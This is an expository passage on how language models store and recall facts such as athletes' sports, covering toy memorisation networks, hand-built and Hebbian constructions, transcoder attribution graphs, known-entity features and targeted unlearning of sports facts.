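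Linsefors, who did most of the work, first looked for the simplest network that still memorises well. She started with a one-layer transformer that reads two tokens and predicts the label as the third. She then made every part optional, trained every combination of parts, and searched for the largest number of facts each combination could learn without error. For each number of facts, she trained 11 copies from different random starting weights. The main analysis counted the facts as learned if at least one copy got them all right.

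The MLP mattered most, and adding it let the networks learn 60% to 373% more facts. Networks with neither an MLP nor normalisation (a step that rescales each vector to a standard length) learned about 208 facts, while the best variants learned the entire table of 1,024. Normalisation helped a lot in networks without an MLP, presumably because dividing a vector by its length is also non-linear.

Attention contributed little. Linsefors compared ordinary attention with two replacements. One gave both tokens the same fixed attention weight. The other had no attention and added two vectors, one from a table for first tokens and one from a table for second tokens. In almost every setting, the plain sum did best and ordinary attention did worst. Ordinary attention can do everything that fixed attention can, so it must have done worse because it is harder to train. Linsefors and Bushnaq conclude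 that attention in this task probably does nothing important beyond adding the two tokens. This agrees with the results from Pythia, where freezing the attention patterns for two-token names reduced accuracy only slightly.

These experiments measure how many facts a network learns in training, which may be fewer than it can store. One variant, with ReLU and normalisation but without biases or a residual connection around the MLP, did almost as badly as networks without an MLP. When a reader reran the experiment, this variant learned at most 504 facts. He then copied in the weights of a network without normalisation that had learned 672 facts, and the variant got all 672 right, so its poor result was a failure of training. For the same reason, a hand-written network could in principle store more facts than a trained one.

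The network for the challenge keeps only the two tables, one layer of ReLU neurons and the readout:

score(l) = Σₙ U(l, n) · ReLU(P(a, n) + Q(b, n))

Here a and b are the two tokens, n runs over the neurons and l is a label. P and Q hold the weights from the first and second token to each neuron, and U holds the weights from the neurons to the labels. This is close to a small version of the effective model of Pythia, but the effective model has five layers of neurons and a residual stream that carries the original sum past them.

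When Linsefors enlarged all parts of the network together, the number of facts it could store grew roughly with the square of the network's width. The number of weights grows in the same way, so each weight stores about the same amount of information in small and large networks. The stripped-down network stored about as many facts as the full transformer, which suggests that the reduction kept the part that memorises.

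### A label whose neurons are all silent

Each label needs several neurons because of the four-name equation. The network has too few neurons to give every label its own set, so labels have to share them.

In Linsefors's scheme, all the neurons of the right label must be inactive. Each label receives a negative weight from its own neurons and no weight from any others, so the right label scores exactly 0 and any label with at least one active neuron scores below 0. Linsefors chose this over the more obvious scheme of activating all the right label's neurons because active neurons can have different strengths. A wrong label with two of its three neurons strongly active could outscore the right label with three weakly active ones. Inactive neurons all output the same value, because ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero.

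Each input weight is −1, 0 or 1. For each neuron, the procedure lists all facts whose label uses that neuron. It gives −1 to the most frequent tokens in these facts, separately for the first and second position. If neither token in a listed fact gets −1, both get 0. All remaining tokens get 1. Every listed fact then gives the neuron an input of zero or less.

Suppose a neuron belongs to the label "baseball" and the table contains three baseball players, George Brett, George Foster and Babe Ruth. "George" occurs most often, so it gets −1. "Babe" and "Ruth" get 0, and every other token gets 1:

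| Name | Sport | Input to the neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Brett | baseball | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Babe Ruth | baseball | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| George Gervin | basketball | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |

The neuron correctly counts against baseball for Michael Jordan. For George Gervin it is inactive, so another of baseball's neurons has to rule baseball out. This is possible because each neuron is used for a different combination of labels, so "George" may be rare on another neuron's list and get a weight of 1. The method fails for a fact if all the neurons of some wrong label are inactive, because that label then also scores 0.

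When 90% accuracy was required, the hand-written networks stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained ones, but their capacity grew with network size at nearly the same rate. When perfect accuracy was required, they fell further behind as the networks grew, and the gap was about 27-fold at one size. Linsefors and Bushnaq take this as a sign of a flaw in the method.

They also tested a hybrid with the hand-written input weights and a trained readout. It stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than a fully trained network, at both standards of accuracy. Much of the original gap therefore came from the crude readout. The rest must come mainly from the input weights, which determine which combinations of tokens each neuron detects. The hand-written weights were still much better than random ones. Networks with random input weights and a trained readout stored clearly fewer facts than the hybrid,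 although their capacity grew somewhat faster with size. This fits the proof by Hänni and colleagues that random layers can compute many ANDs if they are wide enough.

The trained weights differ from the hand-written ones. When a trained network stores only as many facts as the hand-written one, its input weights form three clusters, one around zero, one around a positive value and one around a negative value, which resemble the hand-written network's 0, 1 and −1 but are less sharp. At full capacity, the clusters spread out and nearly merge. The readout differs more, since trained networks give labels strong positive weights as well as negative ones. Trained networks also seem to identify facts by patterns of active neurons, the opposite of Linsefors' rule. This is closer to the idea behind single-step detokenization, in which each athlete activates a different set of shared neurons. But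 the comparison rests on histograms of weights and activations, and nobody has yet traced how the trained networks combine them.

### Storing a complete table with one extra neuron

Bushnaq devised a far more efficient construction for networks with one more neuron than there are tokens in each position. One example uses three first names, three surnames and three labels (0 for baseball, 1 for basketball and 2 for football). Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan and George Brett have their real labels, and the other six name combinations have arbitrary ones.

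| | Jordan | Duncan | Brett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tim | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| George | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The network has one selector neuron for each first name and a fourth neuron whose output is always 1. Each first name sends 0 to its own selector neuron and a large negative number, say −10, to the other two. Each surname sends every selector neuron the label from the table plus 1. "Duncan" therefore sends 1 to Michael's neuron, 2 to Tim's and 3 to George's. For Tim Duncan, the neurons compute

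Michael's neuron: ReLU(−10 + 1) = 0

Tim's neuron: ReLU(0 + 2) = 2

George's neuron: ReLU(−10 + 3) = 0

The first name has selected a neuron, and the surname has written the label plus 1 into it. Adding 1 ensures that the label 0 does not look like a silent neuron. The readout only has to find the label closest to this value v. A suitable formula is

score(l) = 2(l + 1)v − (l + 1)²

The first term comes from the selector neurons and the second from the neuron that is always 1. The formula equals v² − (v − (l + 1))², so it is highest when l + 1 equals v. For Tim Duncan, v is 2 and the scores are 3 for baseball, 4 for basketball and 3 for football, so basketball scores highest. For George Brett, v is 1 and the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so baseball scores highest. For the invented name George Duncan, v is 3 and the scores are 5, 8 and 9, so football has the highest score. The same weights give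 the right label for all nine names.

A larger table works the same way. With n tokens in each position and n labels, the network stores all n² facts in about 3n² weights. The four-name equation does not constrain the network because the large negative weights switch off every neuron except one, so each first name effectively has its own column of labels.

Trained networks probably do not use this construction. It leaves only two neurons active for each fact, while the trained toy networks spread each fact over many. It also needs more neurons than tokens, but Pythia's vocabulary has about five times as many tokens as an MLP layer has neurons. A reader pointed out that a smaller network could use the construction for as many first tokens as it has neurons and leave out the rest. He guessed that this would still perform better than the hand-written weights, but agreed that models are unlikely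 to learn it.

The code is also fragile. With 100 labels, the readout has to distinguish 57 from 58, and an error of more than 0.5 produces an unrelated label. In a language model, the vector that reaches a neuron also contains information about other things, so such errors would be common.

### Facts as sums of outer products

Theorists have approached the same problem by proving how many facts a network of a given size can hold. A fact with L possible answers takes log₂ L bits to specify. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights needed to store N facts grows at least in proportion to N log L. In experiments, the capacity of trained language models grows at this optimal rate, and theorists construct networks to try to explain how MLP layers reach it.

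Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a single matrix. Each input x has a random vector e(x) of length 1, and each answer y has a random vector u(y). The matrix stores every fact as an outer product, the table of all products between the numbers in the two vectors, and adds these tables up:

W = Σ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

where f(x) is the right answer for x. Multiplying W by the vector of one input gives

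W e(x) = u(f(x)) + Σ u(f(x′)) (e(x′) · e(x))

where the sum runs over all other inputs x′. The right answer comes out at full strength, and every other fact adds its own answer in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs.

In 2,560 dimensions, two random vectors overlap by about 0.02. A wrong answer's vector overlaps with the other stored answers by about this much, so each stored fact typically changes the wrong answer's score by 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. With 100,000 facts, these random changes add up to about 0.12, compared with a score of about 1 for the right answer. One matrix with 6.6 million weights can therefore hold a table of this size. In general, capacity is proportional to the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

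This calculation assumes that every input has a different answer, but many athletes share a sport. If 500 athletes share the answer "baseball", their overlaps all affect the same score, and these are small only because the names overlap little. The typical error is then 0.44, the same as for the neuron that covers 500 baseball players in the earlier example. Nichani and colleagues note that a matrix's capacity can fall to about its number of dimensions when answers repeat.

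An MLP can overcome this limit. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the input weights are random and the output weights are again sums over the stored facts. With enough neurons, the MLP approximately raises each overlap to a power k before adding up the answers. For k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001, so the other facts interfere much less. The number of facts can then grow with the number of neurons times the number of dimensions, again apart from logarithmic factors. When they trained networks on the simplest table, in which each input maps to its own counterpart, the capacity grew at the predicted rate.

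They also studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. They proved that it can store all the facts in either the attention weights or the MLP weights, so capacity alone does not determine where a model keeps its facts. Their proof assumes that different relations never share an answer, which is true of capitals and presidents. The assumption would fail if a first name were the subject and a surname the relation, because "baseball" is an answer for many surnames.

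### Short codes for answers

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, found that the construction by Nichani and colleagues needs 5 to 150 times as many weights as their own. Dugan's group builds the MLP from an encoder, which turns each input into a short code for the right answer, and a decoder, which expands the code into a vector that the model can compare with all possible answers.

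The simplest version of the encoder works much like Bushnaq's selector neurons. It uses a gated MLP, in which each neuron passes one weighted sum through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Suppose the input vector has 1 at position i, −1 at position j and zeros elsewhere. ReLU keeps only the 1, so only neuron i is active. The second weighted sum then supplies the number stored for the pair (i, j). For other kinds of input vectors, Dugan and colleagues choose one set of weights at random and find the other by solving a system of linear equations, one for each fact. A solution nearly always exists if there are at least as many adjustable weights as facts.

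A single number per fact would be as fragile as the label values in the 3-by-3 example. Dugan and colleagues therefore give each answer a code of several numbers and use a separate group of neurons for each number. The length of the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, because random projection, which multiplies vectors by a random matrix with fewer output dimensions, roughly preserves the angles between them. Multiplying the code by the transpose of the same random matrix then gives a vector that points more towards the right answer than towards any other. If the answers' vectors are sufficiently distinct, the number of weights is proportional to N log L, which is the theoretical optimum.

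In experiments by Dugan and colleagues, trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer weights than the constructed ones. The gap narrowed to a factor of about four when they kept the division into encoder and decoder but trained both parts. Most of the inefficiency therefore comes from the particular weights they chose rather than the overall design. The hybrid in the challenge gave a similar result when only its readout was trained.

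They also defined a number that measures how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart. It predicted the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs very accurately. The same property limits both, but this does not show that they use the same mechanism, because poorly separated answers would make the task harder for any method.

Linsefors and Bushnaq discovered this construction just before they published their challenge. In preliminary tests on random token pairs, an adapted version stored more facts than even their hybrid, though still far fewer than a trained network. They kept their own method because they thought training was very unlikely to produce random weights combined with an exact solution of thousands of equations.

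### Hebbian memories

In July 2026, the same Stanford group published a simpler construction in *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It also uses a gated MLP, but without an activation function. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. Multiplication can replace the AND gate, because is_Michael × is_Jordan is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 if either part is missing. The method sets the output weights without solving equations. For each fact, it multiplies the answer's vector by the neurons' responses to the input and adds the result to the weights. Such a memory is called Hebbian, after a rule that strengthens the link between things that are active together.

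When the network receives an input q, its output is approximately

Σ v(i) (k(i) · q)²

where k(i) is the stored input of fact i and v(i) is the vector of its answer. The network adds up all stored answers, each weighted by the squared similarity between its input and the query. For random vectors in 2,560 dimensions, the squared similarity is about 1 for the right fact and 0.0004 for any other.

Garcia and colleagues study the margin, the difference between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. For random inputs and answers, they prove that the smallest margin over F facts is at least

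1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the number of dimensions and C is a constant. The margin stays positive if m × d, and with it the number of weights, grows in proportion to F log F. This is again the optimal rate.

They emphasise the margin because a network inside a transformer never receives exactly the stored input, since attention mixes in some noise from other tokens. In one experiment they inserted MLPs of increasing size into a transformer with fixed attention. The MLPs stored all facts as soon as the smallest margin became positive, but the transformer answered reliably only once the margin was clearly above zero. Dugan and colleagues had similarly found that changes that increased an MLP's capacity could make it harder for a transformer to use. A comparison that counts only perfectly recalled facts can therefore favour constructions that would be useless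 in a language model.

The best version of the Hebbian construction, which fits the output weights by least squares, needs 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the constructed networks come within 6 to 10 times of trained ones. Inside a transformer block, the least-squares version comes within a factor of three. These figures cannot be compared directly with the challenge's 9.7 and 3.5, which are based on the number of facts for a fixed network and come from a different task.

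Random input vectors barely overlap, so each input already has its own direction, as if an earlier layer had recognised the person. If an athlete's name is instead the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector of the same length, two players who share a first name have a similarity of about 0.5, and squaring reduces this only to 0.25. Twenty baseball players called Mike would then add 5 points to baseball for a basketball player called Mike, whose own entry adds only 1 point to basketball. Garcia and colleagues allow for such cases with a penalty for crowded inputs, and better-fitted output weights can compensate for part of the interference. Still, the simple Hebbian rule describes a lookup from nearly perpendicular codes, the second half of hash and lookup, much better than it describes the recognition of a name.

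### What equal capacity would explain

AI agents may already have closed the remaining gap in the challenge. Shortly after it was published, one of its authors, apparently Bushnaq, commented that he and Dan Braun had set AI agents to work on it. Within days, the agents had found constructions that seemed to store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. He had not yet verified the results and did not share the details. He had already given the agents a harder goal, to find constructions whose weights and neuron activity also look like those of trained networks.

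If the results hold up, they will show that a trained network's capacity does not depend on something only training can produce. This would be progress, because a method that needs ten times as many neurons as a trained network cannot fully explain how that network stores its facts.

But equal capacity would not show that a trained network uses the same method as a constructed one. Linsefors' silent neurons, Bushnaq's selectors and the Hebbian sums can all store the same small table, though their weights have almost nothing in common. Random labels make the method harder to infer, because the correct answers give no reason to expect one internal arrangement over another. Some researchers doubt that a memorised table has any inner structure to discover.

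A theorem by Garcia and colleagues shows how easily a description can fit without explaining. They prove that any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, once the similarity between inputs is adjusted for correlations between the neurons. Let φ(x) be the neurons' responses to x, let B be the output weights, and let S be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over F stored inputs. The rewritten network computes

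(1/F) Σ B φ(x) φ(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z) = B S S⁻¹ φ(z) = B φ(z)

which is simply the original MLP. The equation holds for any weights for which S has an inverse, including random weights that store no facts at all. It is a useful tool for analysing capacity, but it can't be evidence that training produced a Hebbian memory.

Matching the weights as well as the capacity would be a much stricter test. Even then, the toy networks would differ from Pythia, because they have one layer and learn only a table, while Pythia spreads its lookup over five interdependent layers whose neurons are also used for other tasks. The filtered athletes are also mostly easy cases for Pythia, whereas the toy experiments test networks at the limit of what they can store.

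Another reader asked whether the purpose of understanding was to add new facts, remove old ones cleanly, or find the facts in a layer that also contains general rules. The commenter who had written about AI agents replied that he wanted all three but cared most about finding facts. The constructions do the reverse, starting from a known table of facts and producing weights that store it. They can make editing easy when someone has built the whole layer. Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP of a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts, and the loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. In a trained language model, replacing a whole layer would also discard everything else it does, so an editor would first have to find which weights hold the facts.

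## What sparse features and attribution graphs show about the same recall

The facts in a trained layer are hard to find partly because each neuron responds to many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks that translate a model's vectors or layers into units that are easier to interpret. Researchers have since applied both to athletes' names, in one case with almost the same prompt as the Pythia study.

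### From describing vectors to imitating layers

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector x, such as the residual stream at the final name token, from a few features out of a very large set. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use autoencoders of this form:

a = JumpReLU(W₁ x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ a + b₂

The first line calculates how active each feature is. JumpReLU turns numbers below a learned threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The second line multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

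|x − x̂|² + λ · (number of active features)

so the autoencoder has to copy the vector accurately with few features. It might describe the vector at " Jordan" as 3 times a "Michael" direction plus 2 times a "basketball" direction. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is active.

Google DeepMind's team did not try sparse autoencoders on Pythia, but it predicted that they would learn the obvious features for the first name, the surname and the sport. The team thought it fairly likely that each person had a separate feature too, though only an extremely wide autoencoder could learn these. A reader agreed that a name as common as Michael Jordan's would probably get one. The team expected few meaningful features for groups of people.

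It suggested that these features would not explain the lookup. An autoencoder could show that "Michael" and "Jordan" are present before a layer and "plays basketball" after it, but not how the layer's weights turn the name into the sport. If the features are spread over many neurons, a researcher would in principle have to understand every neuron in the layer.

A transcoder is trained on that step. It reads the input x of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, again with few active features:

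|MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ · (number of active features)

Each feature in a transcoder has input weights and output weights, like a neuron. A feature that computes ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) and writes "basketball" would describe how a model could get from the name to the sport, and a researcher could read it directly from the transcoder's weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that, on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness to the model and ease of interpretation.

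### The graph for Michael Jordan

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a small 18-layer model at Anthropic completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for this model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

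From these features they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other and the answer on a single prompt. They replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder, kept the attention patterns of the original run, and added a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong. With attention fixed, the influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is simply

contribution = a(s) · w(s, t)

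where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s, t) is the weight between the two. If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "basketball" feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of that feature. Ameisen and colleagues then removed everything that had little influence on the answer and grouped similar features by hand.

The simplified graph has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features, including those for Michael Jordan, also affect the answer through attention heads alone, much as L16H20 does in Pythia. The two paths are consistent with the separate subject and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

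Interventions in the model supported the two paths. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the Michael Jordan features strongly affected the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group of features. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect.

The lookup takes place at " Jordan", where the graph is much less tidy. Ameisen and colleagues group together features that respond to "Michael", a layer 1 feature that already identifies the pair "Michael Jordan", and features that respond to other celebrities. The group also includes features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things, one of them more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They call this "a complex set of mechanisms" and note that the Pythia study observed the same.

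The DeepMind team's prediction was therefore fairly accurate. The transcoder found features for the first name, the sport and one very famous person. The celebrity features may be an exception to the expectation that groups of people would have few features. But the graph explains much more about how the model uses the sport than about how it finds it.

Part of the computation is also missing from such graphs. Without the corrections, the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. On one example prompt, features and tokens supplied 80% of the important inputs within the graph, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be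 traced back to the prompt. The rest led back to corrections, which have no inputs in the graph. Removing the less important features typically loses another 20% of the behaviour explained.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining them. The frozen patterns in Pythia suggest that this gap is minor for joining two names. The gap is more serious at the end of the prompt, where the model has to attend to the name before it can extract the sport.

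### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues found features that affect this attention. They asked Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each sparse autoencoder feature at the last token of the name, they calculated

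separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

To find a known-name feature that worked across all four categories, they scored each feature by its lowest separation in any category and chose the one with the highest score. They chose the unknown-name feature in the same way, with the sign reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responds to Michael Jordan and LeBron James, while the unknown-name feature responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented player Wilson Brown. The best separation scores rose gradually through the layers, much as information about the sport builds up in Pythia, and levelled off around layer 9.

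To test whether these features influence behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added each feature's direction to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost every time, while adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly rarer. Refusals became much rarer when they changed the weights so that no component could write the unknown-name direction. In one example, adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

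These interventions were strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. Adding random features of the same strength served as a control, so the vector's size alone does not explain the result. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The same directions changed the attention of the heads that extract facts. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction at the name reduced their attention to the name, even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. MLP 1 in Pythia also seems to affect attention to the name and may do something similar.

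Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same distinction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, by comparing Michael Jordan with a made-up person called Michael Batkin. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

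The attribution graphs suggest that the model refuses by default. Features for "can't answer" receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and features for "unknown name" receive input from a general feature for first names. But if the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal.

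Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, although the corresponding direction could make Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer about a famous player. The two models may work differently, or the very long vector in the Gemma experiment may have overridden evidence that the player was known. Lindsey and colleagues needed activations far above the natural level to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about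 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A feature that responds to known players, films and cities alike cannot determine which sport someone plays, and it can be active even when the model lacks the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising a name and retrieving a fact about it are therefore at least partly separate, which fits the low correlations between the nine facts about Michael Jordan in Pythia.

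### The same table in a more readable form

The layer 1 feature that identifies "Michael Jordan" looks like the neuron that single-step detokenization predicts, but it is part of the transcoder, which may store the same table of names and facts differently from the model it approximates.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the original layer has three neurons for Michael Jordan, each shared with another athlete. A transcoder could replace them with one feature that is active only for Michael Jordan and writes the sum of their outputs. The result for his name would be the same and much easier to read, but it would no longer include the sharing of neurons, which the DeepMind team wanted to understand. The transcoder's output would differ from the original layer's for the invented name Michael Brett, which activates one of the original neurons but not the new feature. Such names hardly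 ever occur in training text, so training does little to correct the difference.

The transcoder's size makes this kind of substitution easy, because it has enough features to use one for each famous person. Its ten million features over 17 MLP layers come to almost 600,000 per layer, compared with about 10,000 neurons in an MLP layer of Pythia 2.8B.

Ameisen and colleagues derive the same constraint as the four-name equation for addition, where a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Their transcoder learned intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. For names, the constraint favors features for individual people, which are an obvious solution regardless of what the original neurons do.

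Chris Olah of Anthropic constructed a case in which a transcoder memorises something that the original network did not. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network calculates the absolute value of each number in its input with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally learns the same two neurons for each number. When Olah made the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) appear in 5% of the training data, the transcoder formed a feature for exactly this input. The general method needs three active features for this input, one for each 1, but the special feature can produce the whole output alone. The penalty on active features therefore favours the special feature if the input is repeated often enough.

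Text also repeats Michael Jordan's name often, so a transcoder could learn a feature for him even if the model had no comparable unit. The comparison is imperfect because the model has clearly memorised facts about him, while Olah's network processes its repeated input like any other. Olah calls the work very preliminary, but it shows that a transcoder's accurate outputs and readable feature do not establish how the original network works.

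Olah proposes comparing the two networks' Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, a small change to the first number affects only the first output. The special feature responds to the sum of the first three numbers, so the same change affects the first three outputs. Penalising such differences during training removed the special feature in the toy example.

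Olah does not recommend matching a real model's Jacobian perfectly. When a feature is spread over several neurons that also represent other things, activating it leaves small traces of those things in the Jacobian, and he sees no reason to reproduce them. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is a readable list of features, but in the sports lookup they come from facts sharing neurons, so a transcoder without them also leaves out the superposition that the Pythia study was meant to explain.

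Cross-layer transcoders can also merge several steps into one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. Merging steps makes the graph easier to follow, but the researchers warn that it can hide real interactions between layers.

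*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network whose computation is known. The first layer computes whether input a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second computes whether both are true. The transcoder gave the right outputs but computed the second layer's result directly from the four inputs, skipping the intermediate step. The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because a feature that is already active can write to more layers while adding little to the penalty.

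A cross-layer transcoder can learn early features that recognise a person and write to all later layers, which closely resembles single-step detokenization. It might do so even for Pythia, whose MLP layers build on one another. The layer-1 feature is therefore only weak evidence that the 18-layer model recognises Michael Jordan in one step. Cutting the paths between that model's MLP layers would be a better test.

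If suppressing the Michael Jordan features lowers the score of "basketball", later layers use the information in those directions, but the intervention does not show which neurons put it there. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the original model and the corrected transcoder version respond to the same changes. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

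Explaining this recall in terms of Pythia's own parameters would require dividing up its weights instead of imitating its layers. Ameisen and colleagues mention early methods for dividing up weights, which had shown initial success at small scale.

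## Removing sports facts without knowing how they are stored

Knowing which layers look up an athlete's sport could help with unlearning, even if nobody can explain how the lookup works. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge, such as personal data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If a few layers hold the facts, a developer could retrain only those layers and leave the rest unchanged. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on the athletes from the Pythia study.

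### Retraining the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues used three larger models, Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. These models can answer questions in more formats than Pythia 2.8B and have general abilities that an edit might damage. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer. They chose the MLPs in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, because the probes' accuracy rose steeply across these layers. They also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how well the probes could read the sport, but left them out, although some may take part in the lookup.

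Guo and colleagues compared their choice of the lookup layers with two methods that select components by their effect on the model's final answer. Causal tracing swaps a component's values between a normal and a corrupted prompt and measures how the answer changes. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. Both methods mostly selected later MLPs, although causal tracing also selected some early ones, especially in Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also retrained all components, all MLPs, or a random selection. The lookup layers, the traced components and the random selection contained equal numbers of weights.

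In the main task, they gave 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes a wrong sport, such as football for a basketball player. They trained each selection of components to minimise

L = λ₁ L(new sport) + λ₂ L(other athletes) + λ₃ L(ordinary text)

The first term falls as the model gives the new sport more probability. The other two penalise mistakes about the remaining athletes and damage to the model's general language ability.

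All selections did about equally well on the prompt used in training. When the researchers instead asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question with four options, models with retrained lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with the other selections.

In a second task, Guo and colleagues trained the models to stop giving "basketball" for any basketball player, without teaching them a replacement. The table shows the share of correct answers afterwards. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to check for general damage.

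| Retrained components | Basketball players, training prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
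| All components | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the training prompt but still picked it in three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. The edit had blocked one way of expressing the fact without removing the fact.

The 11% for the lookup layers is harder to interpret. A model with no information about these players would pick basketball about 25% of the time, so this model picks the right answer less often than chance, but it could do that without losing what it stores about any individual player. None of the other athletes plays basketball, so a model that never answered "basketball" would score perfectly on both groups. The first task is the better test because the model has to change its answer for some basketball players and keep it for others.

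### Attempts to bring the facts back

Guo and colleagues then tried to undo the edits by retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any improvement on the second half would suggest that the old facts were still in the model. When causal tracing had been used to choose what to edit, the models recovered up to 63% of the answers. When the lookup layers had been edited, they recovered about 20%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports and so is no evidence that the old facts remained.

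This is good evidence against choosing components by causal tracing, but weaker evidence for choosing the lookup layers. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe several simpler baselines as competitive in this test, including a random selection of MLPs. An edit therefore doesn't have to target the lookup layers to resist retraining. The advantage in multiple-choice questions is more specific to those layers.

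The researchers also trained probes on athletes they had not edited and applied them to the edited ones. After edits based on causal tracing, the probes could still detect the old sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the old sport least often and the new sport in earlier layers than after other edits. Part of this difference arises because changing a late layer cannot affect the vectors in earlier layers, so a probe there must still detect the old sport.

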